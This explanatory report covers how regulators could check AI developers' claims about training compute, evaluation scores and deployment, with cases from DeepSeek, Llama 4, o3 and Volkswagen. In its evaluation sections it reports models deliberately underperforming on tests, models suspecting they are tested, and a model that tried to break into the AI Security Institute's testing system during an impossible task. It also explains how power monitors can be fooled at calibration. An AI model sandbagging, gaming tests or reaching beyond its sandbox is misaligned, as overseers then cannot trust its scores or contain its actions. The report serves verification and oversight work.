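The company said this stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which has the same computing power as the H100, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The research group Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in its cost estimates, and DeepSeek's chips would have averaged about 35% of that. Chips never reach their peak in practice because they sometimes wait for data. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, so the fairer figure may be nearer 17%, and anything from 17% to 35% is plausible.

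*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with its own formulas, which predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the whole run, including later stages. The agreement is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the formulas use the model size that DeepSeek published.

This kind of check catches a developer that falsifies one number and leaves the others unchanged. If DeepSeek had claimed only 400,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to do 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is beyond an H800 even with 8-bit numbers. But a developer could pass the check by changing several numbers together. Suppose it trained the same model on 45 trillion tokens, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and used 8.1 million chip-hours. It could divide both figures by three and publish almost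 exactly what DeepSeek published. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek did this. Anyone can count the model's weights, because the company released them, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own figures for the tokens and chip-hours.

### The dispute over $5.6 million

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million. In early 2025 that figure became famous as the cost of matching the best American models. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" and said DeepSeek seemed to have counted only the final training round.

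He was right about what the figure covered, but so was DeepSeek, whose report states that the costs exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. This is hard to call misreporting by the definition used here, although many people repeated the figure without the caveat.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with the investment fund High-Flyer. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost $944 million. These estimates don't contradict the $5.6 million, because they cover a whole fleet that was also used for trading, research and work for customers. The FLOP calculation can't show which experiments came before the final run, or whether DeepSeek trained other models it never mentioned.

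Checking the total computing used in a training run cannot show where the training data came from. DeepSeek said it had improved V3's reasoning with help from one of its own R1 models, and the 5,000 chip-hours it listed for this last stage of training do not appear to include developing R1. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had also trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Training on a token takes the same number of FLOP regardless of its source, so a developer can benefit from another company's computing without including it in its own total.

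Knowing the run's size also does little to answer the other two questions. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which can supply 17.9 million chip-hours in a year. After the declared run, 15.2 million would remain, enough for five more runs of the same size. If DeepSeek really had 20,000 chips, the declared run used less than 2% of the chip-hours they could supply in a year.

### Six layers of checks

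Better evidence has to come from inside the data centre or from the chips' makers. The main technical methods compare as follows:

| Method | Lie it could expose | Access it needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of a run | A false description of the run | Code, data and weights | Academic experiments |
| Signed records from chips | A false description, or other work on the same chips | Chips whose security both sides trust | Some features on sale, full records only proposed |
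| Devices that read network traffic | A false description, or other work on the same chips | Equipment on the data centre's cables | Designs on paper |
| Power sensors | Other work on the declared chips | A sensor beside each chip or server | Laboratory trials on single chips |
| Chip registry | Undeclared chips | Sales records and visits to count chips | Private estimates, no international registry |
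| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | None | In use |

The RAND paper groups such methods into six layers. Each should eventually be able to answer all three questions on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network devices, and power or similar sensors combined with re-running. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined government can hide a building from them.

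### Re-running part of the computation

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. They would also keep the data, code and settings needed to repeat the training. An inspector could then start from one checkpoint, retrain the model up to the next, and see whether the result matches the saved copy.

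The inspector needs far less computing power than the developer did. Repeating 1% of DeepSeek-V3's main training stage would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or 13 hours on the cluster that DeepSeek used.

The developer must not be able to change its records once it knows which parts the inspector will check. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one way to prevent this. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of its checkpoints, which would change if anyone altered them, and puts it on a shared ledger. After that, an unpredictable number, such as one from the next block of a blockchain, determines which training segments the inspector repeats. The inspector then measures the distance between the repeated segment's final weights and the saved ones, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment. The two won't match exactly even if the developer was honest, because chips can round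 numbers in slightly different ways.

Storing the checkpoints is a practical problem. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.3 terabytes, and repeating the training requires other saved data too. In *SciCheck*'s scheme, the developer deletes the segments that were not drawn after each full pass through the data. This would save little storage for a large language model, which is often trained on most of its data only once, so a developer would have to publish fingerprints and draw segments more often, perhaps daily.

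Re-running randomly chosen segments of the training run would expose a developer that trained on different data from what it declared, or that invented much of the run. It would probably miss a lie about a single segment out of 1,000, such as one that hid some training on dangerous biology.

A developer might also forge the record. To pass off a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as a smaller one, it would need a false set of checkpoints that reached the same final weights in fewer steps. The RAND paper warns that a cheat may be able to produce results that pass a re-run without doing the original computation, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

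The hardest requirement is access to the code and weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that these could become some of a government's most sensitive secrets. Rival states would therefore have to build a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, then re-run the training there. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that re-running needed another one to five years of research.

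### Records from chips and cables

Some AI chips can already produce part of the evidence. Nvidia and other makers offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing it to each other. The chip signs the result with a secret key to prove which program ran. The RAND paper proposes extending this so that chips sign a certificate for every job, identifying the code and data that produced each model. The chip's basic software would have to require these certificates, because otherwise an operator could omit the certificate for a secret run.

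A government that owns the chips can take them apart and attack them for years, and existing security features may not withstand that. The RAND paper cites 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw built into the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The governments would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and China would find it difficult to trust an American company.

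Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can design them together, keep them simple and add them to existing data centres. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange results. A device on the network cables could record a sample of that traffic, and a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for such a device but does not address undeclared computers. Reading the traffic between individual chips would reveal the most, but would require changing advanced networking hardware, some of which sits in the same package as the chip. A device further from the chips is easier to install but misses more of the traffic.

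Inspectors could also limit the traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The text of a chatbot's answers would fit through the slow connections, but the updates that chips exchange in a large training run would not. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without seeing any code. They thought this possible within a year using existing equipment. The slow connections would hamper legitimate services that send images or video, and the method will work less well as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

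### What a power cable reveals

Power use is attractive evidence because inspectors can measure it without relying on the operator's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power monitoring alone cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. That is probably true of readings from an ordinary electricity meter, but measurements taken beside the chip are much more detailed.

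In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A program trained on these recordings distinguished AI training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. AI training was especially easy to recognise while the chip was updating the model's weights.

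An operator with something to hide would try to disguise that pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to between 48% and 88% for one disguise the program had not been trained on, although a second test raised it to at least 98%.

Kimpson tried a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. His program learned the electrical pattern of the permitted work on one H200 and raised an alarm at anything else. He then hid bursts of training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes, among periods of ordinary use. The program caught all 188 bursts he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

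The monitor's weak point is calibration, when it records permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm's sensitivity. The monitor then missed every sample of one form of hidden training, in which the chip trained a model while also serving users. An operator could therefore conceal this form of training by secretly training for 90 seconds during a half-hour calibration. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would think it was working. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see what code is running during calibration.

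These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about one four-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3. Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to fool the monitor. If every chip in a 2,048-chip cluster raised a false alarm once every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 230 false alarms an hour. They could reduce this number by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips at once.

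For a law with a compute threshold, the amount of hidden computing matters more than its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computing is consistent with a given record of power use. With such a limit, inspectors could add up the computing they have verified and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

That sum will always leave a gap. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer that honestly declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use that computing power for something else.

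### Tracking the chips

Sensors only help with chips that inspectors know about. A registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that a random sample of the chips was there. Cameras could show whether anyone later removed chips.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Three firms produce the high-speed memory they need, and one, the Dutch company ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Chips already sold are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million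 but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

A million chips running at the speed of DeepSeek's would together pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four days. This is a worst case, because most of the missing chips probably belong to many small owners. Still, a registry begun now would have a large gap until inspectors found most of the older chips or those chips wore out.

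Several servers could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and using the delay in its replies to estimate how far away it is. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that indicates which country a chip is in. However, a government that extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, says that current chips aren't protected well enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

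### Finding large hidden data centres

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A building for that many chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with large cooling equipment stands out.

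A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In the test behind the 10-megawatt figure, a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have used only about two megawatts, so a satellite search might well have missed it. A hidden site with 10,000 similar chips, at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, could exceed the EU's threshold in about five weeks and California's in about 11 months.

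These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records may not be enough to identify such a site, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw large amounts of power day and night.

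*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considered whether 100,000 chips could be hidden underwater. It found that this would be technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier to disguise than either, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Inspectors who searched only for exotic sites would therefore miss more practical hiding places.

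For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and search for data centres as a backup. They think the search may work well if only data centres with more than about 50,000 chips matter. The two methods also support each other. If a registry shows that 30,000 chips have disappeared, analysts have a reason to examine a warehouse with new chillers on its roof.

### What could start now

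Three reports that assess which of these methods are ready appear to disagree. MIRI's *Summary* says physical inspections could begin almost immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

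They differ mostly in what they want to verify. Inspectors with permission to enter can count chips and install cameras now. Proving what those chips computed, without revealing either side's secrets, requires a trusted data centre and monitoring devices that nobody has built yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access.

The RAND paper also expects the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, and it considers methods that rely on people the closest to ready. The Oxford report is more sceptical of those methods and doubts that an agreement could rest on them alone. It is more hopeful about the security features in existing chips, which the RAND paper expects attackers to break. Both prefer separate devices to new chip designs in the near term. The Oxford report suggests that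 designing, building and installing such devices might take as little as several months with a focused effort, whereas new chip features would take years to spread.

The estimate of "several months" now looks optimistic, since in late 2026 the published work still consists of a schematic design for a network device and power tests on single chips. But no government appears to have made the focused effort that the estimate assumed. Agreement among the three reports is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the Oxford report shares one author with the RAND paper and another with the MIRI report.

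A domestic regulator could check a training run more easily than a rival state could. California would not need a neutral data centre to check a company in San Francisco, because inspectors could re-run segments of the training on the company's own premises and compare its declaration with its cloud bills. SB 53 does not require developers to keep the records inspectors would need for these checks.

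Developers could start keeping training checkpoints before the other verification tools are ready. If a company had to save its checkpoints and file their digital fingerprints with a regulator during training, inspectors could re-run parts of the work years later. A developer considering a false declaration would then have to allow for the chance that future methods could expose it. It might still take that risk if it expected to get most of the benefit before anyone checked.

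## Can a reported evaluation result be checked?

A training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, but a capability evaluation may leave only a score and some files on the developer's own computers. How easily outsiders can check the score depends on whether the developer overstated or understated the model's capability. A developer that says its model can find a certain kind of software flaw can prove it by having the model find one in code somebody else picked. No demonstration can prove that a model *cannot* find such flaws, because that claim covers every instruction, tool and number of attempts anyone might use. People can refute it only by getting the model to succeed.

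A lie that understates a model's capability is harder to catch than one that overstates it. Suppose a model writes a working attack once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. After 3,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but only with the instructions and tools used in those attempts. Better instructions or a little extra training might raise the rate a hundredfold.

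Outsiders are also less likely to check for understated capabilities than for overstated ones. Customers pay to test a developer's claims of high capability because they are choosing a product, and rivals do so because they want to build a better one. Hardly anyone earns money by showing that a model is more dangerous than its developer reported.

### Misleading scores that nobody invented

A developer can mislead its readers with a score that it really obtained:

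| Practice | Usual effect on the score | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | A re-test with more attempts, better tools or extra training |
| Reporting one of many versions tested | Too high or too low | A list of every version and its score |
| Training on the test questions | Too high | New questions of the same difficulty |
| Testing a different version from the one released | Too high or too low | A digital fingerprint of the tested weights |

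Elicitation can change a result greatly. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt will report 5%, while one that allows 20 attempts and counts any success will report 64%. Both figures are true, but the higher one is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

A developer can exploit luck by testing several versions of a model and choosing which score to publish. On a test of 500 questions, a model that should get half of them right will typically score about 2.2 percentage points above or below 50% by chance. If a developer tests 10 equally good versions of this model and publishes the highest score, it will report 53.4% on average. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the developer could instead publish the lowest score, which would be 46.6% on average.

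Developers can train a model on test questions by accident, because they collect much of their data online, where public tests circulate. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public test, though the leading models scored about the same on both.

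### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and promoted one of them, Maverick, with its rating on LMArena, where it ranked second. Visitors to that site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

But this rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had not released. VentureBeat reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert had pointed out that Meta's own chart described this version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contested votes, in which the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons.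 When LMArena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second to fifth.

The drop to 32nd sounds worse than it was, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same rating. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta said in response to questions that it experimented with all kinds of versions. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

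Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI at Meta, denied a separate, unverified allegation that managers had suggested mixing test questions into the training data. He attributed reports of uneven quality to services that had not finished setting up the models. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

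This looks like misreporting by omission. Meta did get the rating it published, but many readers would have assumed that the rating was for the model they could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a broader problem. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Developers could see how each version did and publish only the one they preferred. To measure how much this helped, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

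LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within normal error. That is correct, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a developer that can choose which rating to publish benefits from this error. With errors this large, the highest rating among 27 identical models would exceed their true rating by about 20 points on average. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. The two figures are compatible because errors get smaller as votes accumulate. An 11-point gain amounts to fewer than two extra votes in every 100.

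Singh and her co-authors also simulated much larger gains, but these are less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that such results depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. If the versions really do differ, much of the gain is genuine, because voters will keep preferring the chosen one. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models.

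LMArena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. This addresses ratings inflated by luck, but developers can still keep the scores of other versions secret. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and hide the scores they didn't like.

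Another of the paper's experiments shows that a developer can raise a score sharply without using any test questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from LMArena, then tested it on 500 similar questions. The model won 49.9% of comparisons when this data made up 70% of the training mix, up from 23.5% with none, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge, not voters on its site, had scored these comparisons. The result still suggests that practice at one style of question can account for part of a high score.

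### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of a product that could detect when it was being tested. In 2006 the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they decided that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat on the emissions tests.

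American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software ran the emission controls fully when it detected that pattern and cut them back on the road. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. They later updated the software to check the angle of the steering wheel, so that it could detect laboratory tests more accurately. The company told regulators and owners that the update would improve durability and emissions.

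The people who exposed the fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected models sold in the United States to prove it. It gave a team at West Virginia University $69,387 to measure some of those cars' emissions, according to the team's own account (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*). In spring 2013 the team drove three cars, two of them Volkswagens, around California with portable measuring equipment on board. It also took the Volkswagens to a state laboratory for the official test, and used one of them to check the portable equipment against the laboratory's.

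Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | On the road, as a multiple of the limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below 1, but about 10 on a hilly route | Not reported |

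The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving. The team did not accuse Volkswagen of anything and warned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions.

California's regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain the gap. For more than 18 months its employees supplied data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults, and in December 2014 the company announced a voluntary recall. The regulators tested the cars themselves and kept asking. They refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. Two weeks later the regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount (the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

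In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion, in addition to American settlements worth $15.7 billion the year before. The diesel scandal has cost it more than €30 billion worldwide. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison (Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025)). Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, denies responsibility. He had agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, less than 0.04% of its total costs, but a court ruled in September 2025 that shareholders may not have validly approved the deal (Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025)).

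It was not even the company's first offence. In 1974 Volkswagen settled an EPA lawsuit over devices that defeated emission controls, for $120,000.

### From cars to AI models

A public AI test has the same weakness as the published driving pattern used in laboratory emissions tests, because the developer knows in advance exactly what it will look like. By measuring the same cars on the road, the West Virginia team found Volkswagen emissions that more laboratory tests would have missed. An AI tester could similarly set tasks that look like ordinary work, from an account the developer doesn't recognise, and compare the results with the official score.

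A developer that wanted to cheat on evaluations, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, might not need special software. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when instructed to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A hidden instruction could therefore lower a score on a dangerous-capability test. If the developer trained the behaviour into the model instead, inspectors could not find it in a line of code, because it would be stored in the model's billions of weights. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, as the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). This could change how they behave, so even an honest developer may report a wrong result.

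The West Virginia team also had advantages that AI testers often lack. They could test a Volkswagen without asking the manufacturer. Most outsiders reach an AI model through its developer's own service, so the developer can see their questions, change the model or close their account. If the weights are published, anyone with enough chips can test the model in private. Nitrogen oxide emissions also have a legal limit and a standard instrument for measuring them. A 35-fold excess is hard to explain away, while two honest AI testers can easily disagree by several percentage points.

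Delay is a bigger problem. Volkswagen sold the cars for about six years before anyone published the discrepancy, then resisted for another 18 months. Developers often replace a model within a year, so the same delay would let a developer profit from a false report for the model's whole commercial life. Regulators ended Volkswagen's delay by using their power to keep new cars off the market. California's AI law gives the state no such power over new models, though the European Commission can restrict access to them.

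### When a re-test disagrees

Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and an outside tester gets 52%. Each used 500 questions of the same kind. For two scores, p₁ and p₂, on n questions each, the typical error in the gap between them is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/500) ≈ 0.031

The standard error of the gap is 3.1 percentage points, so the eight-point gap is about 2.6 times the standard error. If the model performed equally well in both tests, a gap at least that big in the developer's favour would occur by chance about once in 200 re-tests. That is strong evidence of a real difference, but a regulator that re-tested 200 honest developers should expect to see about one such gap.

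The regulator has to decide how large a gap justifies an investigation. If a developer accurately measured a score of 52% but reported 60%, the regulator would have about a 50% chance of seeing a gap of eight points or more. Investigating every gap of five points or more would raise the chance of catching this developer to about 91%, but about one in 18 honest developers would also be investigated. Small exaggerations are much harder to detect. For a two-point gap to be as convincing as an eight-point gap is here, the developer and the regulator would each need about 8,000 questions.

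Comparing answers question by question is more powerful. If both sides used the same 500 questions, and the model got 60 right only in the developer's test and 20 right only in the re-test, the gap would still be eight points. But it would be about 4.5 standard errors, because the difficulty of the questions affects both scores equally. The tester can calculate this only if the developer shares its result for each question.

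Even a gap that chance can't explain may have an innocent cause. The testers may have used different instructions, tools, time limits, numbers of attempts or versions of the model. One of them may have run the model on a badly configured service, as Meta said some companies were doing with Llama 4. Safeguards may have blocked answers in one test but not the other. Marking rules can also affect the score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers because of how the model phrased them. When it accepted answers in the form "The best answer is A", the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, The Decoder reported.

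The gap was much larger for OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult math test. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which created the test, found that the released version solved about 10%. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and more computing power per question, and the two evaluations used different sets of problems. These differences could explain the whole gap without any fabrication, but customers who expected 25% would still have been disappointed.

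A tester should therefore confirm that it used the same weights as the developer, then repeat the developer's test with its exact instructions, tools and marking rules. If the gap between their scores disappears, the tester can restore the differences one at a time to find the cause. If the gap remains, the regulator has good reason to demand the developer's internal records to find out whether the developer knew its score was wrong.

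If a developer reports 52% and an outside tester finds 60%, that is weaker evidence of lying than the reverse, because the tester may simply have used better elicitation. The comparison is fairest when both use the same budget and methods. If the outsider still gets a much higher score, the developer should explain the difference. Developers could make this comparison easier by reporting how the score changes as they allow more attempts or computing power. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the model can probably do more.

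### Who can test the models in late 2026

How much an outside tester can learn depends on what the developer allows:

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The public service | Whether ordinary users can get more from the model than the developer reported |
| A version without safeguards | Whether the model lacks a skill or only refuses to use it |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs that the model cheated or suspected a test |
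| Permission to train the model further | Whether a little practice brings out a hidden skill |
| The developer's own test records | Which results the developer left out |

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the broadest access to AI systems. Its staff tested more than 30 of the most advanced systems in its first two years, on subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) and the report it summarises. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements dating from 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had let both bodies test versions of its system ranging from fully protected to unprotected.

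No British or American law appears to give either institute a right to this access, so a developer with something to hide could refuse it or offer only the public service. The British institute also made agreements with Germany and Australia in 2026 (AI Security Institute). The Australian agreement covers sharing research and good testing practice, and does not oblige any developer to give access to its models.

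Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right to demand access to a general-purpose model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised, with some exceptions, to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

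Private evaluators depend on the access they can negotiate with developers. METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to test the next model has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor paid by the company it audits.

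### Making a false score harder to defend

A developer can't prepare for a test whose questions stay secret. Singh and colleagues note that developers whose models answer LMArena's questions through their own service can collect them all. An evaluator that sends a secret test to a developer's service reveals the questions in the same way. It could instead run the model on computers that the developer can't read, but then the developer has to trust the evaluator with the model's weights. Otherwise the evaluator needs new questions each time, much as Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving tests for cars. Secrecy also stops outsiders from spotting bad questions or wrong answers, so evaluators should publish tests once they stop using them.

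A full record of every question, answer and setting would help show whether a model earned its score. The AI Security Institute once accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert. A model that cheats successfully will look more capable at the task than it is, and someone who sees only the score will not know. The institute uses automated monitoring to look for cheating, but says this may miss some cases. Complete records are also long, and a dishonest developer could edit them, so developers should file digital fingerprints of the records with the regulator as soon as each test ends.

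Records of published tests can't reveal the tests that a developer kept to itself. Drug trials had the same problem, and American law began requiring researchers to register them in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease and found that 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, after registration became standard. Other changes may have contributed, such as better treatment for patients in the comparison groups. AI developers could register each dangerous-capability test before running it, so that a missing result would be obvious. Each registration would include the version to be tested, the number of attempts allowed and the method for marking answers.

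None of this gives outsiders a reason to spend money looking for understatement, but a regulator could provide one by offering a reward to anyone who showed that a model was substantially more capable than its developer had reported. If a serious attempt costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the reward has to exceed $4 million to make the attempt worthwhile. If 50 teams each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded, so 50 failures would make the developer's claim more believable.

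Developers already pay for related work. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past all of its safeguards on a set of biology questions with a single method. The reward was for defeating safeguards rather than finding an undeclared capability, and it was too small to fund much research.

A public contest to bring out a model's ability to design weapons would be dangerous, so the regulator would have to vet the teams, supervise the work and keep the methods secret. It should also pay teams that get a higher score than the developer reported, without assuming that the developer lied. Otherwise every improvement in elicitation would be treated as evidence of dishonesty, and developers would have a reason to keep good testers away from their models.

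## Can claims about how a model is used be checked?

An evaluation happens once, but a deployment claim covers what a model does every day afterwards, on many machines and for many people. Nobody outside the developer sees all of that. Customers see the answers they get, and victims see some of the damage. Usually only employees see near misses and experiments with the safeguards off. How far anyone can check a claim depends mostly on which of these groups can see the relevant evidence.

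| Claim | Who can see the truth | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The service runs the declared model | Customers, in part | Outside tests or signed statements from the hardware |
| Safeguards work in the public product | Customers | Outside tests |
| Only approved customers get a less restricted version | The developer | Access logs |
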